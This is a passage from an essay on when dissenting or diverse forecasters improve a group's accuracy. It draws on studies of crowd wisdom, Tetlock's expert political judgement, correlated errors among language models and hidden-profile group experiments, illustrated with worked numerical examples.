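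Mixing people of different backgrounds often adds little to a crowd's accuracy. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used surveys and simulations to compare small crowds of both kinds. They say a mixed crowd does better only if people's social identity predicts their estimates, the difference between the social groups is at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth.

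An invented example shows why all three matter. Ten people guess the turnout at an election. The city dwellers guess 62% on average and the country dwellers 58%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group.

| Who guesses | Expected squared error if turnout is 60% | Expected squared error if turnout is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten city dwellers | 14 | 19 |
| Ten country dwellers | 14 | 59 |
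| Five of each | 10 | 35 |

If turnout is 60%, the two biases cancel and the mixed crowd does best, but its typical error is only 3.2 points instead of 3.7. If turnout is 65%, both groups guess too low, and a crowd of only city dwellers would do better. In both cases, the mixed crowd's mean squared error is lower than the average of the two uniform crowds' by 4, the square of half the gap between the groups. This helps if you don't know which group to trust, but it is small compared with the other sources of error.

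In *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), a press release about the study, Nisbett says that demographics are often only weakly connected to numerical judgement. A group that wants people who make different mistakes would do better to look at their past forecasts than at their backgrounds. These findings don't affect the other good reasons for a jury or a parliament to include all sorts of people, such as fair representation.

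### When adding worse judges helped

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, produced the clearest case of weaker judges improving a crowd. They changed how people thought. In their largest experiment, 3,695 people each estimated somebody's weight from a photograph. They told some of them to reason carefully and gave them unlimited time. Others had seven seconds and instructions to rely on their intuition. The table gives the average error in pounds:

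| Method | One judge | Crowd of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 31.6 | 27.2 |
| Intuition | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Half and half | 35.6 | 19.8 |

The intuitive judges were less accurate than the careful ones, both individually and as a crowd. Yet replacing half of the careful judges with intuitive ones cut the crowd's error by 7.4 pounds, or about 27%. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 13.6 pounds, so the gain could be quite small.

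If the two crowds had always erred on the same side of the truth, the error of their average would have been midway between their own errors, at about 30 pounds. It was much lower, so for many photographs one crowd must have guessed too high and the other too low. This is surprising, because you would expect the same photograph to mislead people in the same direction. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

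In another experiment, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup. Keck and Tang measured each person's errors against bookmakers' odds. The errors of two careful judges or two intuitive judges had a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.41 for one of each. Crowds of 31 careful or 31 intuitive judges had a Brier score of 0.75, and mixed crowds scored 0.69, where lower is better. Giving a win, a draw and a loss one chance in three each would have scored 0.67, so mixing the two methods improved the forecasts but left them slightly worse than a guess made with no knowledge of football.

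Keck and Tang warn that on some tasks, such as formal logic, intuition may be so much less accurate than analysis that adding intuitive judgements would make the group less accurate. Political forecasting probably falls between those tasks and ones where intuition helps, since a quick impression of a leader may be worth something, but an analyst who has never heard of the country can't have one.

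People can also arrive at different methods without anyone assigning them. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, asked 947 people to predict the latest US inflation figure before the government published it, and 1,198 people to estimate the number of sweets in a bowl. Participants could use decision aids, which were pieces of information or ways of interpreting it. Crowds whose members chose their own aids were more accurate than crowds whose members received aids at random. This was because people chose a variety of aids, which made their errors vary, and not because most people chose the most useful ones.

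This fits Sumner's picture of worker ants, each studying the question in their own way. A manager who makes every analyst use the single best source may raise each analyst's accuracy and still get a worse forecast from the group. But the participants in these experiments were trying to be right, and Atwell and Twyman did not test dissenters who pick a source because nobody else trusts it.

### Economists who disagree more and miss by more

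Professional economists' forecasts seem to provide evidence against diversity. Reia and Fontanari found that when forecasters of American output disagreed more, the group's error was larger. They used a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that averaged about 37 economists each quarter between 1968 and 2019. The correlation between diversity and the size of the group's error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead.

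This is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, because the theorem is about one set of forecasts at a time and the correlation compares different quarters. Suppose three economists forecast growth in a calm quarter and again in a turbulent one:

| Quarter | Forecasts | Actual growth | Average squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
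| Turbulent | 0, 5, 10 | 2 | 25.67 | 16.67 | 9 |

The theorem holds in both quarters, but the turbulent quarter was harder to forecast, so average error rose by more than diversity did.

The correlation also does not show that disagreement does harm. Reia and Fontanari simulated unbiased, independent forecasters with the same spread as the real economists. Adding people to such a group always improves its expected accuracy, yet the simulations produced even higher correlations, between 0.37 and 0.44. Wide disagreement among economists therefore suggests that the forecast is uncertain, and it would be a mistake to make it look more certain by dropping the dissenters.

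Across 8,650 sets of forecasts for ten economic indicators, the mean beat every individual forecaster only 1.7% of the time. It beat more than half of them in 66.8% of the sets, compared with 99.8% for the mean of the simulated forecasters. The most likely reason is that real economists share errors. In 85% of the sets, the mean was further from the truth than chance would easily explain if the forecasters had been unbiased.

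In the case described earlier, about 85% of the economists beat the mean because four of the 39 forecasts were wildly off. Dissenters who are that wrong can distort a plain average, and a median would have limited the error.

Nobody knows beforehand which economists will beat the mean next time, so Reia and Fontanari go too far in concluding that the wisdom of crowds owes its reputation to selective attention to its successes. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* reports more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The crowd's answer was better than about 65% of individual answers on average, a similar advantage to the one among the economists. That is unimpressive on a single question, but the crowd was also more consistent than the individuals, and few people can beat two thirds of others on question after question.

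Enlarging a group doesn't remove a bias its members share. In a study by Nobre and Fontanari, students guessing the number of candies in a jar were 16.5% too low on average. When the researchers drew random subgroups, those of five had the best chance of coming within 5% of the truth, at 14%. A single guess was more likely to be that close than the mean of twenty or more, because the means of larger groups stayed near the students' overall average, which was too low. Similar students judged the length of a paper strip well, and on that task larger groups were always more likely to be close. A group needs people whose errors differ if its members share a bias, but otherwise it can add almost anyone competent.

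### Measuring what one person adds

To find such people, a group has to measure each person's effect on its forecast, which an individual accuracy score does not do. The contribution method from *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, which David Budescu and Eva Chen designed, works as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer and score the mean forecast of everyone who answered it.
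2. Remove one person and score the mean of the rest.
3. Record the difference as that person's contribution, which is positive if the group did better with them.
4. Repeat this for every question the person answered, and average the results.
5. After doing the same for everyone, drop the people whose average contribution is not positive. On new questions, weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

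A forecaster with a poor score can earn a positive weight this way. In the example with ten countries and three coups, the dissenter who always said 60% scored worse than her four colleagues, who always said 10%. But including her forecasts improved the group's score from 0.25 to 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale, so her contribution is +0.03.

The same example shows a weakness in the method. Removing one of the four better-scoring analysts raises the mean from 20% to 22.5% and slightly improves the group's score, from 0.220 to 0.216. Each of the four therefore has a small negative contribution, so the method would drop them all and keep only the dissenter. The forecast would then be 60% everywhere, which scores 0.30, worse than the full group's 0.220.

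This happens because a contribution measures which way a person moves the group but not how much weight that person should get. The four analysts' forecasts were all below the mean, and the mean was too low. Under the formula given earlier, the best weight for the dissenter is 40%, which produces a forecast of 30% and a score of 0.21. A large crowd would rarely have only one positive contributor, so the problem should usually be much milder. A small committee should check the combined forecast on questions not used to set the weights before using the method.

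Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. It beat both an unweighted mean and weights based on each person's own accuracy. It also worked on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. They attribute its success to identifying people who consistently do better than the crowd. If so, most of the gain came from finding good forecasters, and less came from inaccurate people who helped by being different. The method allows for inaccurate dissenters who help the group, but the results give little reason to think such people are common.

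### Language models as extra forecasters

A language model is an easy newcomer to test, because it can answer every question and its forecasts can be included or left out freely. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a forecasting system built on language models. On one public benchmark, the system matched superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top performers. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, it did worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone.

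So a forecaster that was less accurate than the consensus still improved it. Whether such a forecaster helps can depend on the weight it is given. In a hypothetical case, suppose the market has a mean squared error of 0.10, the model has 0.14, and the mean product of their errors is 0.09. A plain average would score 0.105, worse than the market alone, but a combination with a weight of one sixth on the model would score 0.098. Someone who tried only the plain average would wrongly conclude that the model had nothing to add.

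Adding more models may help less than adding the first. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

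Those were not forecasting questions, so the correlations for political events could be higher or lower. But if the errors of equally good, unbiased models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging four of their forecasts would leave 85% of a single model's squared error, and averaging a thousand would still leave about 80%. A group of human analysts who all consult such models might also lose some of its variety, much as Pescetelli's similar participants did after searching the web.

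## The accuracy record of contrarian political analysts

IARPA did not choose its volunteers for holding unpopular views, so we can't learn from their scores how accurate dissenters are. Experts who comment or advise on politics for a living are a better guide, and Philip Tetlock followed 284 of them for about twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on some 28,000 forecasts by economists, political scientists, journalists and others. (*The dismal performance* (2010) gives a total of 82,361, which probably counts every probability separately.)

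A typical question had three possible outcomes, as Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, in effect giving each a probability.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If three out of ten countries had coups, an analyst who gave every country a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would have no discrimination, because she didn't distinguish the countries that had coups from those that didn't.

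### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking predicted how well they forecast, but their education, experience and access to classified information did not. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to Gardner and Tetlock (2011) in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, hedgehogs apply one favourite theory everywhere and often call things certain or impossible, while foxes draw on many sources, doubt themselves and often say "however".

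Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores from the book on a combined scale, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.070 |
| Rule that cautiously extends recent trends | 0.035 |
| Rule that aggressively extends recent trends | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
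| Two rules based on how often each outcome occurred recently | −0.025 and −0.045 |

Hedgehogs would have done better if they had given every outcome the same probability. The gaps look small on this scale, but the best foxes explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, and the statistical models 47% on average.

Extreme political views made hedgehogs much less accurate but made little difference to foxes. Hedgehogs also did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory. According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, when events went against hedgehogs, they changed their minds by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Foxes changed theirs by 59% of the required amount.

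In a post for Econlib (2007), Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The questions left out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent, so a guesser who spread the probability evenly never wasted any on them. Berkeley undergraduates who answered similar questions did far worse than the experts. This is a reasonable defence of expertise, but not of the hedgehogs, who did worse than foxes on the same questions.

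The book gives no support to people who reject a consensus because experts forecast badly, since the experts at the political extremes did worse than the moderates. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that Michael Gove, who was a leading campaigner for Brexit, had cited the book as grounds for doubting the many experts who opposed it.

Tetlock's comparison of thinking styles is only indirect evidence about dissenters, because a hedgehog can hold the majority view with total certainty and a fox can reach an unusual conclusion and give it a 30% chance. Hedgehogs and dissenters do overlap, since hedgehogs are overrepresented at the extremes of opinion. Someone like Sumner is a mixture, because he argues from one big idea but would bet with the consensus.

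The dissenters the public hears are probably less accurate than dissenters in general. Tetlock found that better-known experts were slightly less accurate. He says a television producer will choose the guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over the one who thinks little will change. Politicians also seize on experts' most extreme views, according to *The trouble with experts*.

### The hedgehogs' defence

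Gardner and Tetlock think the most plausible defence of hedgehogs is that they make a disproportionate share of the correct predictions of big surprises. Hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the correct predictions are worth the false alarms is a value judgement.

Tetlock tried to give contrarian analysts credit for their correct extreme forecasts, but LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus made up for the number they got wrong. Adjusting for question difficulty didn't close the accuracy gap either, and partial credit for near misses did so only when it was implausibly large.

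Some experts defended their wrong forecasts as "the right mistake". In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), Tetlock gives the example of Dick Morris, a Republican pollster who wrongly predicted that Mitt Romney would win that year's presidential election. Morris argued that it would have been worse to underestimate Romney. That may excuse a partisan supporter, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a forecast.

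The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that hedgehogs are better at predicting what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy. Milton Friedman said in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down, and he was right when more eclectic economists were wrong. Sumner's claim about monetary offset is a forecast of this kind, so Tetlock's scores may not apply to it. Gardner and Tetlock agree that Cochrane's idea deserves a test, but they doubt it, partly because experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated chains of events. A test would also be difficult because a forecaster whose prediction fails can say that the government never adopted quite the right policy.

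Hedgehogs have one clear advantage in being hard to distract. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. Each expert's answers should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and among foxes it was 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they forecast no better than the hedgehogs.

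### Predicting collapse every year

Suppose a regime survives for nineteen years and falls in the twentieth. The consensus puts the chance of collapse at 5% every year, and a doomsayer puts it at 90% every year. A third forecaster puts it at 30% in three years, including the last, and 3% in the others.

Suppose also that a neighbouring government can prepare for a collapse at a cost of 1 a year, and that a collapse would cost it 10 if it were unprepared. It should then prepare whenever the chance of a collapse in a given year is above 10%.

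| Forecaster | Squared error in the year of collapse | Average over 20 years | Government's total cost if it follows the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.90 | 0.048 | 10 |
| Doomsayer | 0.01 | 0.77 | 20 |
| Selective dissenter | 0.49 | 0.034 | 3 |

Although a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm here, following the doomsayer still costs twice as much as following the consensus. If a miss cost fifty times as much as a false alarm, the consensus forecast of 5% would be enough to justify preparing every year. When misses are very costly, governments should act on small probabilities, so forecasters don't need to exaggerate them.

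Adding the doomsayer to nine analysts who say 5% raises their mean to 13.5% and worsens its score from 0.048 to 0.055. If the nine had been complacent and said 1%, he would still have made the mean slightly worse. He would help a group of 29 who all said 1%, because their mean would rise only to about 4%, closer to the true rate. But anyone more worried than the others would have had a similar effect.

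A forecaster who always predicts collapse easily beats others if people check the forecasts only after a regime falls. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, which had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information perfectly, and another used the same information but always added 2.5. Their mean squared errors over all the outcomes were 0.67 and 6.96. Over the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the exaggerating forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

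*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk of a disaster if they expect people to check their forecasts only after one happens. If someone does check when no disaster has come, the forecaster can say that it is only a matter of time, as some of Tetlock's experts said about the break-up of Canada or Nigeria.

### People who called the last surprise

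Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey. The analyst who correctly called six extreme events, the most in the survey, was the least accurate overall. Denrell reported in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

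Denrell's other example is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The blog Daily Speculations objected that the survey data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. This is a fair complaint because luck can greatly affect a single analyst's record over three years.

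The mechanism doesn't depend on those data, though. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme outcomes.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Economic growth averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two forecasters each have an indicator of next year's growth whose error also has a standard deviation of one point. Because the indicator's error varies as much as growth does, the best forecast is halfway between the indicator's reading and 2%. The careful forecaster reports that midpoint, and the overreacting forecaster reports the reading.

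| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of booms (growth above 3.5%) that they predict | 16% | 66% |
| Share of their boom predictions that are right | 63% | 30% |

If both types are equally common, a person who has just predicted a boom correctly has about an 80% chance of being the overreacting type. Someone looking for a good forecaster should therefore be wary of the person who predicted the last crisis.

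But overreacting forecasters can be more useful in a group. If ten forecasters of each type have separate indicators with independent errors, the mean of the overreacting forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the careful ones. Each careful forecaster has pulled the forecast halfway back towards 2%, and averaging doesn't undo that. The overreacting forecasters' errors are mostly noise, which cancels out in the average. The two groups do equally well when each has three members.

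One result in Tetlock's book supports including hedgehogs in a group. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. Tetlock's hedgehogs included libertarians, socialists, optimists and prophets of environmental doom, so their worst mistakes probably offset one another.

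### Ten contrarians with one theory

Contrarians, people who habitually dissent, are often less varied than Tetlock's hedgehogs. They may share an ideology, read the same few writers or apply the same theory. If the errors in the ten overreacting forecasters' indicators had a correlation of 0.8, the expected squared error of the group's mean forecast would be 0.82, compared with 0.46 for the careful group.

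Averaging the forecasts of ten equally accurate, unbiased analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces squared error by only 18% compared with a single analyst, about the same reduction as from 1.2 independent analysts.

Suppose ten mainstream analysts each have an error variance of 100, and ten contrarians each have an error variance of 200. Errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each camp and zero between the camps.

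| Forecasts combined | Best total weight for contrarians | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mainstream analysts | – | 82 |
| The same ten and one contrarian | 29% | 58 |
| The same ten and ten contrarians | 33% | 55 |

The first contrarian is very valuable despite being half as good as the others by this measure. The other nine add almost nothing. A panel that wants the benefit of dissent should therefore consider how many camps it includes rather than how many people, and a dissenter who joins a crowded camp is unlikely to help much.

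Mainstream analysts have the same problem when they depend on one source. In American midterm elections, Senate polls miss by an average of three points in one party's favour, according to The New Republic's *2014 Midterm Predictions* (2014), so analysts who all rely on polls will be wrong in the same direction. *Predicting Elections* examined 452 expert forecasts of the vote in four presidential elections and found that experts followed the polls. The typical expert was 7% less accurate than a simple average of the polls on the same day. A combination of the expert forecasts, the polls and a forecast based on fundamentals, the conditions that usually shape elections, had 24% less error than the experts and 19% less than the polls.

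### When partisan mistakes cancel

Shared errors do less damage to a group's average forecast if another camp errs in the opposite direction. Suppose every Republican analyst overestimates the Republican result by 15 seats, every Democratic analyst underestimates it by 15, and each analyst also has an independent error with a variance of 100. The average forecast of ten analysts from one party would have an expected squared error of 235, compared with 50 for one analyst from each party and 10 for five from each.

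Brendan Nyhan, in *New NYT* (2014), made this argument about television pundits, most of whom predict that their own side will win. For the 2006 midterm elections, an average of dozens of published predictions was more accurate than separate panels of Republican and Democratic insiders, according to the Pew Research Center. In 2012, the historian David Silbey averaged as many pundits' predictions as he could find and got about 275 electoral votes for Barack Obama and 263 for Mitt Romney, according to the blogger Yastreblyansky (2014), in *Annals of Derp*. Obama won by 332 to 206. The average picked the right winner but gave him about 57 votes too few, so the partisan mistakes had not fully cancelled out.

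The truth does not necessarily lie between two parties' forecasts. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, linked economists in the Wall Street Journal survey to their political affiliations. When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, and their forecasts were less accurate. If the Democrats had no bias under those presidents, an evenly mixed panel would still have been 0.15 to 0.2 points too optimistic, which is better than a panel of Republicans but worse than a panel of Democrats.

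### Automatic contrarians

An independent dissenter agrees or disagrees with the consensus depending on the evidence, while an automatic contrarian always reverses it. If the consensus is 90%, the contrarian says 10%, so anyone who knows the consensus can work out his forecast.

An automatic contrarian can still improve an average. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. If four such experts say 90% and the contrarian says 10%, the mean is 74%, which is much closer to 70%, and the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21. But the experts could get the same improvement by lowering their own forecasts to 74%. And if they really are right 90% of the time, including the contrarian raises the group's expected error from 0.09 to 0.12.

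An independent dissenter can be useful even if she is usually wrong when she disagrees. Suppose the consensus gives an 80% chance to its favoured answer on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and is right on 80 of them:

| | Independent dissenter | Automatic contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they disagree with the consensus | 20 | 100 |
| Consensus is right when they disagree | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
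| Consensus is right when they agree | 68 of 80 (85%) | They never agree |

The independent dissenter is wrong in 12 of her 20 disagreements, but the consensus is less reliable than usual when she disagrees. If the group learned to put 60% on its consensus when she disagrees and 85% when she agrees, its expected squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.15. The group learns nothing from the automatic contrarian, because he disagrees just as often when the consensus is right as when it is wrong.

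Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* suggests finding people who can beat the experts by scoring only their disagreements with the consensus, adding points when they are right and subtracting points when they are wrong. With one point for each, the independent dissenter would score −4 and fail. That is the right result for choosing someone to follow instead of the consensus, but a group deciding whether to listen to her needs to know only whether the consensus is less reliable when she disagrees.

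The group should compare its record on those 20 questions with the probabilities it gave at the time. If it had already given only 60% on them, because everyone could see they were hard, her disagreement added nothing. Twenty questions is also a small sample. A consensus that is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer out of 20 right, so a group that tested a hundred useless dissenters should expect about three of them to look as good as she does.

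## What dissent does in a discussion

A group can use a dissenter's forecasts without talking to her, but talking to her may also change what her colleagues know and where they look for evidence. This can improve the group's decision even if nobody gives her view any weight. An analyst who wrongly predicts a coup may prompt one colleague to check the army's pay records and remind another of a report he had thought too minor to mention. A third may admit to doubts he had kept quiet because everyone else seemed sure.

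### Facts that nobody puts together

Psychologists study how groups share information with a task called a hidden profile. All the members know certain facts, and each also knows facts that the others don't. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each member holds alone.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), students formed three-person committees to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate was described by ten facts, some good (she can concentrate for long periods) and some bad (she is a know-it-all). The table gives the number of merits, then the number of drawbacks.

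| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members know | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Facts that only one member knows | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| What any one member sees | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| What the committee knows altogether | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 6 |

C is the best candidate, and 87% of students who saw all 40 facts in a trial run chose C. But each committee member sees only 24 of the facts, which make C look the worst. Only 11% of students who saw one member's sheet chose C.

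If all three members arrive preferring A, nobody has a reason to mention the two drawbacks of A that each of them knows, so the committee can agree on A within a minute. Suppose instead that one member prefers B, which is just as bad a choice. To argue against A, she mentions the two drawbacks she knows, so each of A's supporters then knows four, as many as its merits. They reply with the four drawbacks of B that they know between them, and she ends up knowing all six. D still looks good until they discuss its drawbacks too, and by then somebody is likely to ask about C. She helped by giving the others a reason to share what they knew, even though nothing in her case for B pointed to C.

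### Groups in which everybody was wrong

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985. They found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was split up. They expected disagreement to help, but groups with two competing wrong favourites found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups with one wrong favourite. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues blame the method, because Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions.

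Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore let each student study the facts and choose a candidate alone, and then formed the groups according to those choices. They dropped 14 of their 149 groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
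| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Groups of three whose members all initially preferred a wrong candidate did nearly four times as well if they disagreed. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates.

The videotapes suggest that disagreement helped by bringing out more facts. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed mentioned no facts and only compared preferences. Some of the extra talk was about C. Groups that disagreed mentioned 58% of the facts about C even when nobody preferred it, compared with 46% in groups that agreed.

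The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is weaker than it appears in the table. By the paper's own test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 2 of 28 groups and 12 of 46 about 4% of the time. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, the figure is about 7%. An earlier study by much the same team also gave little support. Only 5% of its groups with a lone dissenter found the right answer, compared with none of the groups that agreed. Half of the groups in which all three members disagreed found it, but there were only three options, so one member of each of those groups had been right from the start.

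The students also had help that real committees lack. Their instructions said that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member held facts the others didn't have. A team of intelligence analysts can't know whether sharing their facts would reveal a clear answer.

We also can't tell from the results how often a mistaken dissenter talks a group out of a correct view, because none of the groups with a hidden profile started with a majority for the right candidate. This matters to an analyst who thinks the consensus is probably right. Suppose it is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a mistaken dissenter raises the group's success from 7% to 26% in the other 20. She rescues about four decisions, so the group would do better without her if she also talked it out of the right answer in more than four of the 80 cases. When there are only two possible answers, though, she is right whenever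 the consensus is wrong. Raising the group's success from 7% to 62% in those 20 cases would rescue eleven decisions, so she would help overall if she talked the group out of fewer than eleven right answers.

### Authentic and contrived dissent

The students who disagreed in these groups believed what they argued, so their dissent was authentic. A group without a dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, as some intelligence agencies do, but this produces contrived dissent, in which a person disagrees because the role requires it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that contrived dissent works as well as authentic dissent, and Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments she and her colleagues ran to test this.

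In the first, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low award, under $150,000. The messages they thought came from the others were prewritten. In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for a high award, and participants learned either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

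Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the view they already held, so an exercise meant to make them doubt that view seems to have reassured them.

Nemeth's second experiment, published in 2001, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if she believed her own case. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds with a dissenter who typed from a script. She was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

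- nobody knew what she really thought;
- everybody knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing;
- everybody knew that she believed it.

Afterwards participants suggested as many solutions as they could. The authentic dissenter led them to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates did, whatever they believed. The third devil's advocate held the same view as the authentic dissenter and typed the same words, and differed only in that she had been asked to argue for it.

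Nemeth suggests that people engage less with somebody who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. That is plausible, but the experiments measured thoughts and solutions, and a longer list of solutions doesn't always contain a better one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that reading a dissenting message alone may not have the same effect as arguing with a dissenter in a group. They cite two reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, although some of the gain may come from the structure it gives a discussion.

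Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favourite option. Confidence explained much of the effect, which makes sense because people who are sure of a choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

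### Which kind an analyst who expects to be wrong supplies

An analyst like Sumner, whose own research points one way although she would bet the other way, is an authentic dissenter in most respects. She reached the view herself, nobody assigned it to her, and a good argument could change it. But unlike her, the authentic dissenters in Nemeth's experiments seemed to believe their position outright. Neither experiment included someone who argued for her own view and added that she was probably wrong.

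The devil's advocate who believed her case is the most useful comparison. Her sincerity did not help once the group knew that she had been assigned the role, so an analyst who begins with "let me just put the other side" can expect the same reaction, even if she is sincere. This complicates the advice to give both her own view and the figure at which she would bet, because her colleagues may use the figure as an excuse to stop thinking about her view. She could reduce the problem by setting out her evidence and answering questions before giving her bet.

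Ellie, the entomologist who defends a theory because too few people are working on it, would probably have less effect than a sincere dissenter. Nobody appointed her to dissent, but she never believed the theory, so her colleagues can't talk her out of believing it.

The hidden-profile results suggest that a dissenter should raise objections to the consensus that her colleagues can answer, because an objection may lead somebody to share a fact that settles it. She can also ask each colleague what they know that counts against their own view. Neither approach helps if they have all read the same reports and have nothing else to share.

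A forecaster who dissents while expecting to be wrong may break a false unanimity. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger frees other people even if the challenger is wrong. Suppose five advisers publicly support an invasion, but two privately have doubts about supply lines. If a colleague objects for a bad reason, such as a misreading of the enemy's strength, the two may still find it easier to raise their doubts, which the group can keep after rejecting her reason.

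### Disagreeing with yourself

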